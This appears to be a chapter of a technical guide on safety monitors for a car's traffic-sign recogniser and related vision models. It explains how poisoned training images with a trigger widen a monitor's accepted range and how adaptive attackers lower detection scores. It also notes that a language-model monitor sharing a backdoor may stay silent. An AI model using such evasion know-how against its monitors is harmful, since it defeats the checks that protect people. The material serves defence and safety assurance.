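
### Choosing a monitor by hazard

| Hazard | First choice | What a monitor based on training data adds |
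|---|---|---|
| The detector loses a vehicle for a few frames | Flicker rule | Little, if the images look normal |
| The detector never reports a pedestrian | Geometric LiDAR check | A warning if the scene is unusual |
| The car follows too closely | STL rule with a gap measured by radar | Nothing |
| The recogniser misreads a stop sign in every frame | Comparison with a map | A second chance, if the activations are unusual |
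| Dirt or water on the lens | Edge and brightness checks, with a map of critical areas | These checks already use the training data |
| A new type of vehicle | Geometric LiDAR check to avoid a collision | An alarm that tells engineers to collect more data |
| Fog that affects the camera and LiDAR together | ODD rule that lowers the speed early | Evidence of fog when the weather data is wrong |

The team could compare the sign recogniser's output with a map and add a rule that a sign's class may not change as the vehicle approaches it. Both checks need almost no computing. The map comparison matters more because only it can catch a sign that the recogniser misreads the same way in every frame.

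## Whether a runtime monitor catches a poisoned model

A monitor can miss a backdoor for the same reason that a clean test set does. If the team fitted the monitor to the poisoned training data, the triggered images helped define what it classifies as normal.

### How poisoned images widen a monitor's limits

A box monitor accepts an image if its activations stay within the ranges recorded in training. Suppose it watches two features of one speed-limit class, and an attacker has added 30 images of stop signs with a yellow square, falsely labelled as that speed limit. The network learns the false labels, so the program that builds the monitor counts these images as correctly classified and includes their activations. At runtime, a stop sign with the square produces the point (0.7, 2.1):

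| Images used to build the box | First feature | Second feature | Result for (0.7, 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Alarm |
| Clean and poisoned images together | 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 2.3 | Accepted |
| Poisoned images as a separate cluster | 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.9 to 2.3 | Accepted |

The combined box also accepts (0.9, 1.4), a point unlike any training image, so the poisoning can make the monitor miss ordinary errors too. Clustering excludes that point but puts a separate box around the images with the trigger, so the monitor still accepts them. Ignoring the most extreme 1% of values doesn't help much either, because it removes only about ten of the 30 poisoned images. A monitor that measures the distance to the tenth-closest training image would also accept the sign, because it would find enough poisoned images nearby.

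The monitor may be more likely to catch clean-label poisoning, because the training data then contains the square only on genuine speed-limit signs. A stop sign with the square is therefore a new combination, and its activations may fall outside the box.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues more generally that a trigger is indistinguishable from the other features in a dataset without knowledge of what natural images look like. A yellow square that appears on many speed-limit signs could be a genuine marking, so the monitor needs information from outside the poisoned data to treat it as suspicious.

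Feature-based monitors sometimes work. *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports detecting triggered inputs with high accuracy. But even a monitor whose box of accepted activations was built from clean images will accept a triggered stop sign if the network gives it the same activations as a genuine speed-limit sign.

### STRIP, SCALE-UP and BaDExpert

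Some checks look for triggered inputs by testing whether the network's prediction changes when the image is altered. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend the incoming image with several other images and classify each blend. The prediction for a clean stop sign should change from blend to blend, while a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's class. The check averages the entropy of the predictions over the blends and raises an alarm when the average is low. The team sets the threshold using clean images, so it doesn't need to know the trigger.

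On the German sign benchmark, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Ten blends were enough, and they added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 the network needed per image. If the car acted on single frames, that rate would still mean about 11 false alarms an hour, based on the alarm budget's figure of 2,160 frames an hour with signs in view.

STRIP relies on the trigger working on any image. An attacker targeting only stop signs could plant a backdoor that activates only when an image contains both the square and a stop sign. Blending disturbs the stop sign, so the model's answer may change as it does for a clean image. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers unless the defender already has triggered examples.

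*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) brightens the image instead. It multiplies all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, caps them at the maximum, and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. A triggered image usually keeps its class. The check slowed classification by about 5%, because a graphics card processed all the copies at once. Each copy still needs a full network run, so the delay could be much longer on a car computer with no spare capacity.

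BaDExpert, by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), uses two altered copies of the suspect network. The team briefly retrains one copy on clean images with deliberately wrong labels, which makes it forget the normal task but keep the backdoor. It retrains the other on the same images with correct labels, which weakens the backdoor. If the original network outputs class $c$ for image $x$, the check computes

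$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{retrained}}(c \mid x)}{p_{\text{backdoor}}(c \mid x)}$$

and rejects the image if the score is low. This happens when only the copy with the backdoor agrees with the original. The check adds two network runs per image, and the main experiments used 2,000 clean images to prepare the copies.

Xie and colleagues compared all three checks on CIFAR-10. The detection scores below give the probability that a check rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The last column counts rejected clean images as errors. The corresponding figure for the unprotected network is 94.1%.

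| Check | Small patch | Clean-label, CL attack | Clean-label, SIG attack | Slight warping | Average of 12 attacks | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 99.1% | 84.7% | 40.3% | 49.8% | 70.2% | 84.8% |
| SCALE-UP | 96.4% | 96.3% | 69.6% | 66.3% | 83.5% | 77.0% |
| BaDExpert | 100% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 93.1% |

BaDExpert is clearly the strongest here, but its designers ran the comparison. Guo and colleagues measured 92.5% for SCALE-UP against the warping attack on the same dataset, compared with 66.3% in the table. They also measured 97.0% against an attack whose trigger varied in position and appearance, as a real sticker would.

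BaDExpert's score dropped to 92.3% on "natural" triggers, which are patterns that a clean network has learned by accident from ordinary data, and to 87.0% when the attacker designed the trigger to avoid the check. SCALE-UP fell to 46.7% when the attacker trained the network to evade it, although adding random noise to the images then disrupted the backdoor.

### Checks on object detectors

STRIP and SCALE-UP work poorly on object detectors, which output many objects per image. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted both to a detector for synthetic traffic-sign images and tested them against seven attacks. STRIP's detection score averaged 53.8% and SCALE-UP's averaged 47.1%, about the same as guessing.

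The paper's own check, TRACE, scored 91.4%. It blends the image with different backgrounds, because the detector's confidence changes less for a false object created by a trigger than for a real one. It also pastes a small stop sign at many positions. If a trigger makes objects vanish, the detector also misses a sign pasted near it, and the missing objects can reappear when the sign covers the trigger.

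One of the attacks was triggered by two ordinary objects appearing together. Against it, TRACE scored 85.3%, STRIP 59.1% and SCALE-UP 35.4%. SCALE-UP rated clean images as more suspicious than triggered ones.

TRACE is too slow to check every frame. The recommended settings use 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasting, which add about 80 detector runs per image, or 2,400 a second at 30 frames a second. TRACE also gave much less protection against an attacker who controlled the training and knew about the check. In the strongest version of that attack, its score fell to between 59% and 62%, while the backdoor still worked 58% to 73% of the time. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe TRACE as resistant to adaptive attacks.

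Experiments with TRACE also showed that detectors recognise stop signs so confidently in any surroundings that a clean stop sign behaves like a trigger. TRACE has to compare suspicious objects with reference pictures to filter out clean signs. A simpler consistency check could raise false alarms on these safety-critical signs.

### When the monitor has the same backdoor

A second learned model can serve as a monitor if it disagrees with the first when a backdoor activates. *SpecGuard* (2026) applies this idea to language models by comparing a model with a smaller draft model that predicts its output. If the draft model has learned the same response to the trigger, both produce the malicious text and the monitor may raise no alarm. A voter that compares two sign recognisers trained on the same poisoned images could likewise miss the backdoor if both give the same wrong answer.

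The effect on safety can be large even if triggers are rare. Suppose a fleet approaches a million stop signs. The recogniser misreads 1,000 of them through ordinary errors and another 100 because of a trigger. A monitor that misses 10% of ordinary errors reduces the 1,000 to 100. If it accepts every triggered sign, all 100 of those misreadings remain:

| Monitoring | Ordinary errors left | Triggered errors left | Total |
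|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| One monitor that accepts the trigger | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Two such monitors, with independent ordinary misses | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| One such monitor and a map that misses 10% of both kinds | 10 | 10 | 20 |

A team that tested the single monitor only on ordinary errors would expect 110 misreadings to remain instead of 200. The second monitor also does very well in such a test, but it catches no triggered signs. The average understates the danger at a junction where an attacker has put a sticker on a sign, because that sticker can make every passing car misread it.

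### Further training can make a monitor less useful

A monitor's value can depend on the network it monitors, even when the two share no data or sensors. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli studied this in the CARLA driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They saved a driving network at five stages of its training and paired each version with the same emergency-braking monitor. The monitor had no learned component and used LiDAR, which the network did not.

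Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, made up of 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random variations. The researchers then replayed each drive exactly and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash. They defined coverage as the share of crashes that the monitor prevented. The comparison between the second and fifth versions is the most revealing:

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
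|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier vehicle traffic, the fifth version alone crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. Terrosi and colleagues explain that the network had learned to handle many of the situations where the monitor used to help. The remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent.

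With the monitor, the fifth version crashed an average of 0.174 times per kilometre across the four traffic levels. A team that reused the coverage measured on the second version would have predicted 0.107, an underestimate of 39%.

The study shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The simulated car was very unsafe, the results come from a single training run, and the researchers don't claim that the numbers apply to real vehicles. The small difference in normal traffic could be chance. With the monitor, the fifth version was safer than the first at every traffic level, so training did not steadily make the car worse.

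### Keeping the monitor independent

**Separate data.** The team should fit and calibrate its monitors on the trusted set or other separately sourced images. The box example shows why, and BaDExpert's results also depend on clean images. However, none of these experiments compares the same vehicle monitor fitted to clean data and to poisoned data. Even a monitor fitted to separate data may miss an attack if it reads the poisoned network's activations, because the trigger could move them into the normal range. A small second network trained only on trusted images would avoid this problem. The trusted set may be too small to train it on all 43 classes, but could be enough for a narrower task, such as recognising stop signs.

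The LiDAR monitor in the simulation prevented 54% to 76% of crashes without using the network's sensors. A monitor for the sign recogniser can use a map as its separate source, and that map should come from a survey or a road authority. If the carmaker builds the map from its own recognisers' output, it may contain the same wrong sign.

For the worst hazards, the team should prefer written rules to learned scores, because a rule such as "brake if the measured gap is shorter than the braking distance" has no training data to poison. The rule still needs a trustworthy measurement of the gap, and the simulation shows that even a rule-based monitor can lose coverage when the network changes. Learned scores remain useful where nobody can write a suitable rule.

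Alarms should also go to the team responsible for the data. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that runtime monitoring flags a backdoor but doesn't remove it. The same sticker would keep triggering the backdoor in every car until the team found the poisoned images and retrained the network.

Input checks may be more useful for this purpose than for deciding when to brake. Eleven false alarms an hour are too many for a car to act on, but the car could upload the flagged images. If several cars report the same physical sign, the team can send someone to inspect it, run a slow check such as TRACE on the images, and search the training data for the same marking.

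The team should screen flagged images like any other new data before training on them. Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether training a network on its monitor's alerts would further reduce the monitor's coverage, but did not test it. The team should therefore keep some flagged images for testing, and retest the network and monitor together after each retraining.

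## Testing the monitors and assembling the evidence for release

Before release, the team has to show that the model and its monitors are safe enough together and that the car remains usable despite the monitors' alarms. A monitor that rejects every image misses no errors, but it makes the car unusable. The test results therefore have to cover both the errors a monitor misses and the correct answers it rejects.

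### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Dario and colleagues measure both with three quantities. Let $f(x_i)$ be the model's output for image $x_i$ and $y_i$ the correct answer. The monitor's decision $m(x_i)$ is 1 if it rejects the image and 0 if it accepts it. Over $n$ test images,

$$\text{SG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) \ne y_i,\; m(x_i) = 1]$$

$$\text{RH} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) \ne y_i,\; m(x_i) = 0]$$

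$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i,\; m(x_i) = 1]$$

Safety gain (SG), residual hazard (RH) and availability cost (AC) are each a share of all images. SG is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects. RH is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor does not reject. AC is the share that the model gets right but the monitor rejects.

Suppose the sign recogniser misreads 50 of 1,000 test images, and the monitor rejects 40 of those along with 80 that the recogniser read correctly. The safety gain is 4%, the residual hazard is 1% and the availability cost is 8%. The safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate, which is 5% here.

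These formulas give every error the same weight, so the team should also calculate the residual hazard for the dangerous errors alone, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign. For the stop-sign requirement, the team should count whole approaches to a junction instead of single frames.

Research papers more often report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a monitor gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random familiar one. AUROC averages the monitor's performance over all thresholds, but the car will use only one. It also doesn't measure whether the model's answers were correct.

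Even an AUROC computed from right and wrong answers doesn't reflect how common errors are. As with the model assertions, when the model makes fewer errors, a smaller share of the alarms is justified, but the AUROC stays the same. *Trust Your Generator* (2024), which proposes its own monitor, also warns against relying on AUROC when one group is much larger than the other.

### The runway-detection experiment

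Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector, and synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. They removed about a third of the original training images because they lay outside the operational design domain (ODD). They trained the detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

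An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or reported a false one. A predicted box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered, so some of the errors were boxes in slightly the wrong place.

The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path. The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor used the same four image properties as the air-taxi study by Torens and colleagues. The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor used boxes around the activations of correct detections. The last column below follows from the others:

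| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
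| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the residual hazard fell by almost half, but the system lost 39% of the detector's correct outputs (31.1 of 79.8 percentage points). The monitors rejected 40.8% of all images and caught 48% of the errors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41% of them.

The gains from different monitors nearly add up, but much the same pattern would appear if the monitors rejected images at random and independently. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that the monitors complement each other, although Dario and colleagues emphasise it as such. Only the OMS monitor did clearly better than chance on its own. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two removed more errors but left the error rate on accepted images almost unchanged.

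About half of the loss of availability comes from the ODD monitor, which is supposed to reject images from outside the approach path whether or not the detector gets them right. An aircraft on a normal approach would probably trigger that monitor less often than this test set did.

The researchers then damaged the test images in five ways, each at three strengths, and ran the OOD and OMS monitors on them. These are five of the 15 conditions:

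| Damage | Detector wrong | Images rejected by OOD monitor | Residual hazard with OOD monitor | Residual hazard with OMS monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly changed brightness | 28.1% | 81.0% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 20.4% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| Strong defocus blur | 61.6% | 100% | 0% | 48.6% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0% | 76.9% |

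The OOD monitor left no errors in six of the 15 conditions, but it rejected at least 99.8% of the images in each of them. Rejecting nearly everything is reasonable under strong noise, where the detector was nearly useless. In medium fog, however, the detector was still right on 74% of images, and the monitor rejected most of those too. The monitor did worst on medium frosted blur, which nearly doubled the detector's error rate but triggered few alarms.

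Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images because such damage is rare. Overall, they conclude that availability with these monitors is still too low for deployment in safety-critical systems.

### Choosing a threshold with a risk-coverage curve

A stricter threshold lowers the residual hazard and raises the availability cost. A risk-coverage curve displays this trade-off for every threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs the monitor accepts, and risk is the error rate on those inputs:

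$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \text{SG} - \text{AC}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{RH}}{\text{coverage}}$$

The runway detector with all three monitors had 59.2% coverage and 17.7% risk. As coverage shrinks, risk falls steeply if the monitor is useful but stays the same if it rejects images at random.

Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, uses the curve to test whether a network can meet a safety requirement. The example is a network that assigns a class, such as "road" or "car", to each pixel of a street image. Henriksson measures its risk as

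$$\text{risk} = 1 - \frac{|P \cap L|}{|P \cup L|}$$

where $P$ is the area the network assigns to a class and $L$ is the true area. Coverage is the share of pixels the monitor accepts.

One requirement was an overlap of at least 95%, which means a risk of at most 0.05, and another was a coverage of at least 50%. Without a monitor, the network failed the overlap requirement. When Henriksson tightened the monitor's threshold until the risk fell to 0.05, coverage dropped to 62%, so the network met both requirements. No threshold could have achieved an overlap of 98%. In that case, a team has to change the requirement, improve the network or narrow the ODD.

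This curve came from the network's training images, so new images would probably give a worse one. Coverage doesn't show which pixels the monitor rejected, and the 38% it rejected could include every distant pedestrian. Henriksson could not test a third requirement, about sequences of ten frames, because the dataset had too few labelled frames per second. A carmaker that sets such a requirement needs continuous, labelled recordings to test it.

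The sign recogniser's team should take the permitted risk from the safety analysis, then measure the coverage that remains. Henriksson at first set the target at each network's accuracy on normal images, but this forced better networks to reject more images. The team should also choose the threshold on one set of signs and report results on another.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a monitor misses a share $p$ of errors, the probability that it misses none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below $p$, the team needs enough trials to bring this probability down to 5%:

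$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a miss rate of 1%, that is 299 trials, or roughly 300. Every miss raises the number:

| Claim at 95% confidence | Trials with no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

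The team has to fix the number of trials in advance. If it keeps testing until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred images of ten doctored signs, 30 of each, are closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten trials without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 26%.

A monitor is likely to pass only if it performs much better than the claim requires. If it catches exactly 99% of misreadings, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. At 99.9%, the chance is 74%. A monitor and a map that each catch 90% of misreadings would together catch 99% if their misses were independent, so even then they would almost certainly fail.

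Natural errors are too rare to provide enough trials for testing the monitors. The stop-sign requirement assumed one misreading in 1,000 approaches, so a test car would need about 300,000 approaches to encounter 300 misreadings. The team can create errors with stickers, dirt and artificial fog, but it should also test the monitors on every natural error it has recorded, because the artificial ones may be easier to detect. False alarms take less effort to measure. To support a limit of one false alarm per ten hours, the team needs about 30 hours of continuous driving with no false alarms, or 47 hours with one.

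### Why no amount of testing covers an unknown trigger

Three hundred trials with a yellow square put an upper bound on the miss rate for yellow squares, but not for other triggers, such as a blue triangle or two cars overtaking at once. The team also can't sample fairly from all possible triggers, since even a 5-by-5-pixel black-and-white pattern has more than 33.5 million versions.

Mileage has the same weakness. A million kilometres without a failure can support a claim about roads like those the cars drove on. But a car with a poisoned model will produce the same record as a clean one if the attacker waits until after the test to put up the trigger at a junction of their choice.

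The team doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger to test a monitor that doesn't use the recogniser's images. In a test called fault injection, software replaces the recogniser's correct answer "stop" with a speed limit, and the team checks whether the map comparison raises an alarm in time. The comparison receives only the wrong answer and the car's position, so the result doesn't depend on which trigger caused the error. The result holds as long as the attacker can't also alter the map or the position. This test doesn't work for a monitor that uses the recogniser's activations, because each trigger could affect them differently.

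### What the law requires

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity in the countries that apply it, which include the EU's members, the UK and Japan. A manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system to get a new type of vehicle approved. The manufacturer must also assess and reduce the risks to that vehicle, including those from suppliers, watch for attacks after release, and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats doesn't include training-data poisoning, but the general duty to assess risks is broad enough to cover it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, an authority must share information about its cybersecurity assessment with other authorities at least 14 days before it grants a first approval.

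**The UN rules on automated driving** are newer. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted them on 24 June. They apply to systems that do all the driving, so they don't cover a car whose driver has to supervise it. One of the two parallel texts is a global technical regulation, which countries put into effect through their own law. China is preparing mandatory standards based on it, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

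The other text is draft UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave these countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027.

Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, and monitor and report how the vehicles perform on the road, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The vehicles must also store safety-relevant data. The global version of the rules requires a safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The evidence on poisoning and monitors would belong in the safety case.

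**The EU's AI Act** is the most explicit about poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pretrained components. But Article 2 exempts systems covered by certain product laws, including those on approving motor vehicles, from most of the Act, so Article 15 doesn't directly bind the maker of a type-approved car. The European Commission must still take Article 15's requirements into account when it adopts certain later rules under those vehicle laws.

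**Aviation** is in a similar position. In November 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the specifications to each area of aviation. EASA's earlier concept paper on machine learning is guidance, not law, but EU aviation has binding rules on information security, known as Part-IS. According to Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*, these have applied since October 2025 or February 2026, depending on the organisation.

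### What voluntary standards add

The following standards are not legally binding in themselves, but a manufacturer can use them as evidence when seeking approval, and a customer can require them by contract.

| Standard | Subject | Use against poisoning | Use for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems | No specific method | Time limits and safe states after a fault |
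| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough | Excludes cybersecurity threats | Search for unknown dangerous scenarios, including after release |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Requirements for datasets and their management | Measures during operation, supported by an assurance argument |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering | Threat analysis and agreements with suppliers | Continuous watch for new threats and weaknesses |

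Poisoning does not fit fully within any one of these subjects. It is an attack, but the resulting model has no broken part and behaves as it was trained to. A team that follows only the two older safety standards could therefore overlook it. The cybersecurity standard provides a process for identifying the threat, but no method for training a resistant network. The team therefore has to include poisoning in both the threat analysis and the safety analysis.

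ISO 26262 also fits learned components poorly. Its part on software lists 75 techniques for reducing risk. For the most demanding safety level, about two thirds don't apply to machine learning or would need adapting, according to Henriksson. ISO/PAS 8800 filled part of this gap in 2024.

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes a draft European standard that covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems and names both data poisoning and model poisoning. The standard could help a carmaker choose measures even where the AI Act doesn't apply. None of these documents sets a permitted poisoning rate or a maximum residual hazard. *Trust Your Generator* reported in 2024 that no known standard prescribed a method for detecting OMS inputs.

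### An assurance argument for the sign recogniser

An assurance argument sets out the evidence for a safety claim and what that evidence does not establish. AMLAS is a published method for building one, with steps that run from the system's safety requirements through data, training and testing to deployment. Henriksson and several co-authors used it to write a complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator.

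For the sign recogniser, the main claim could be that, on dry roads at up to 100 km/h, the car fails to respond to a misread stop sign in at most one of 100,000 approaches. The results below are invented for the example:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker controls at most 430 training images | Source records, hashes and blind relabelling; the team left out the public dataset | Someone inside the company could have altered the records |
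| Planted backdoors of up to 430 images don't survive training | No success in 300 trials with real stickers on different signs | Other triggers, and an attacker who finds a better method |
| The recogniser misreads at most one stop sign in 1,000 | No misreading in 3,000 approaches to different signs | Regions and lighting missing from the test |
| The monitor and map together catch 99% of misreadings within 0.6 seconds | No miss in 300 injected errors at different junctions | Map errors on new or altered roads |
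| The car can stop after an alarm | Braking tests with the alarm at the latest permitted moment | Worn tyres or an unexpectedly wet surface |

Multiplying the misreading rate of one in 1,000 by the 1% of misreadings that the monitor and map miss gives the main claim's rate of one in 100,000. Each of the two results has only 95% confidence, so the confidence in both together could be as low as 90%. The calculation also assumes that the monitor and map catch natural misreadings as reliably as injected ones. If the recogniser tends to fail at newly built junctions, which the map doesn't yet contain, the true rate will be higher.

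The figure applies only to ordinary errors, because an average is a poor guide to the risk at a junction that an attacker has chosen. The team should therefore make a separate claim about attacks, without a probability. They could state that the planted backdoors failed, that the map catches a wrong sign whatever the trigger, and that a junction missing from the map lacks this protection. A reviewer can then decide whether the car should slow down at unmapped junctions.

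### Monitoring after release

The team can use the doubts in the argument to decide what to watch once the cars are on the road. For each alarm, the car should store the image, the location, the monitor's score, the versions of the model and monitor, and what the car did next. An alarm log contains no errors that the monitor missed, so the team can't judge the residual hazard from it. The cars should therefore also upload a random sample of frames without alarms, and every case in which the recogniser and the map disagree.

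The main difficulty is getting correct labels. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 publications and web articles on monitoring deployed models in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. They note that correct labels are often unavailable in operation, so teams watch for drift instead, meaning a change in the inputs or in the mix of predictions. Drift is only an indirect sign of errors, and a single sticker can cause a serious error without changing the averages.

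A carmaker has a better source of labels than most companies because many cars pass the same sign. If 40 cars read a sign as "stop" and every later car reads it as a speed limit, either the sign or something on it has changed. Staff can look at the images the same day.

The team should decide before release which findings lead to action:

- **A rise in alarms across the fleet.** With 1,000 cars driving an hour a day and one false alarm in ten hours, the team would expect about 100 a day. If alarms were independent, chance alone would rarely push that above 130. A higher count could mean bad weather, a faulty camera batch or a new type of sign.
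- **Repeated errors in one condition.** The team collects more images of that condition and retrains. Until then, it can narrow the ODD.
- **Several cars misreading one sign.** The team treats this as a possible attack and doesn't retrain until it has checked the sign and the training data.
- **A tampered data source.** The team removes everything from that source, even if no car has made an error.

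Before retraining, the team should put new images, including flagged ones, through the same source controls and screening as the original data. It should screen old and new images together. Screening only the new images could miss an attacker who adds ten images a month, because each batch would contain too few of the attacker's images to form a visible group.

The new network also needs new tests. Terrosi and colleagues found that further training can reduce the share of crashes a monitor prevents, and Henriksson found that monitors quickly lost the ability to recognise unfamiliar images once a network began to overfit, or memorise its training data. Before sending out an update, the team should recalibrate the thresholds, repeat the planted-poison tests and measure the residual hazard again. It should also keep the previous version ready so it can reverse the update if alarms become more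 frequent.
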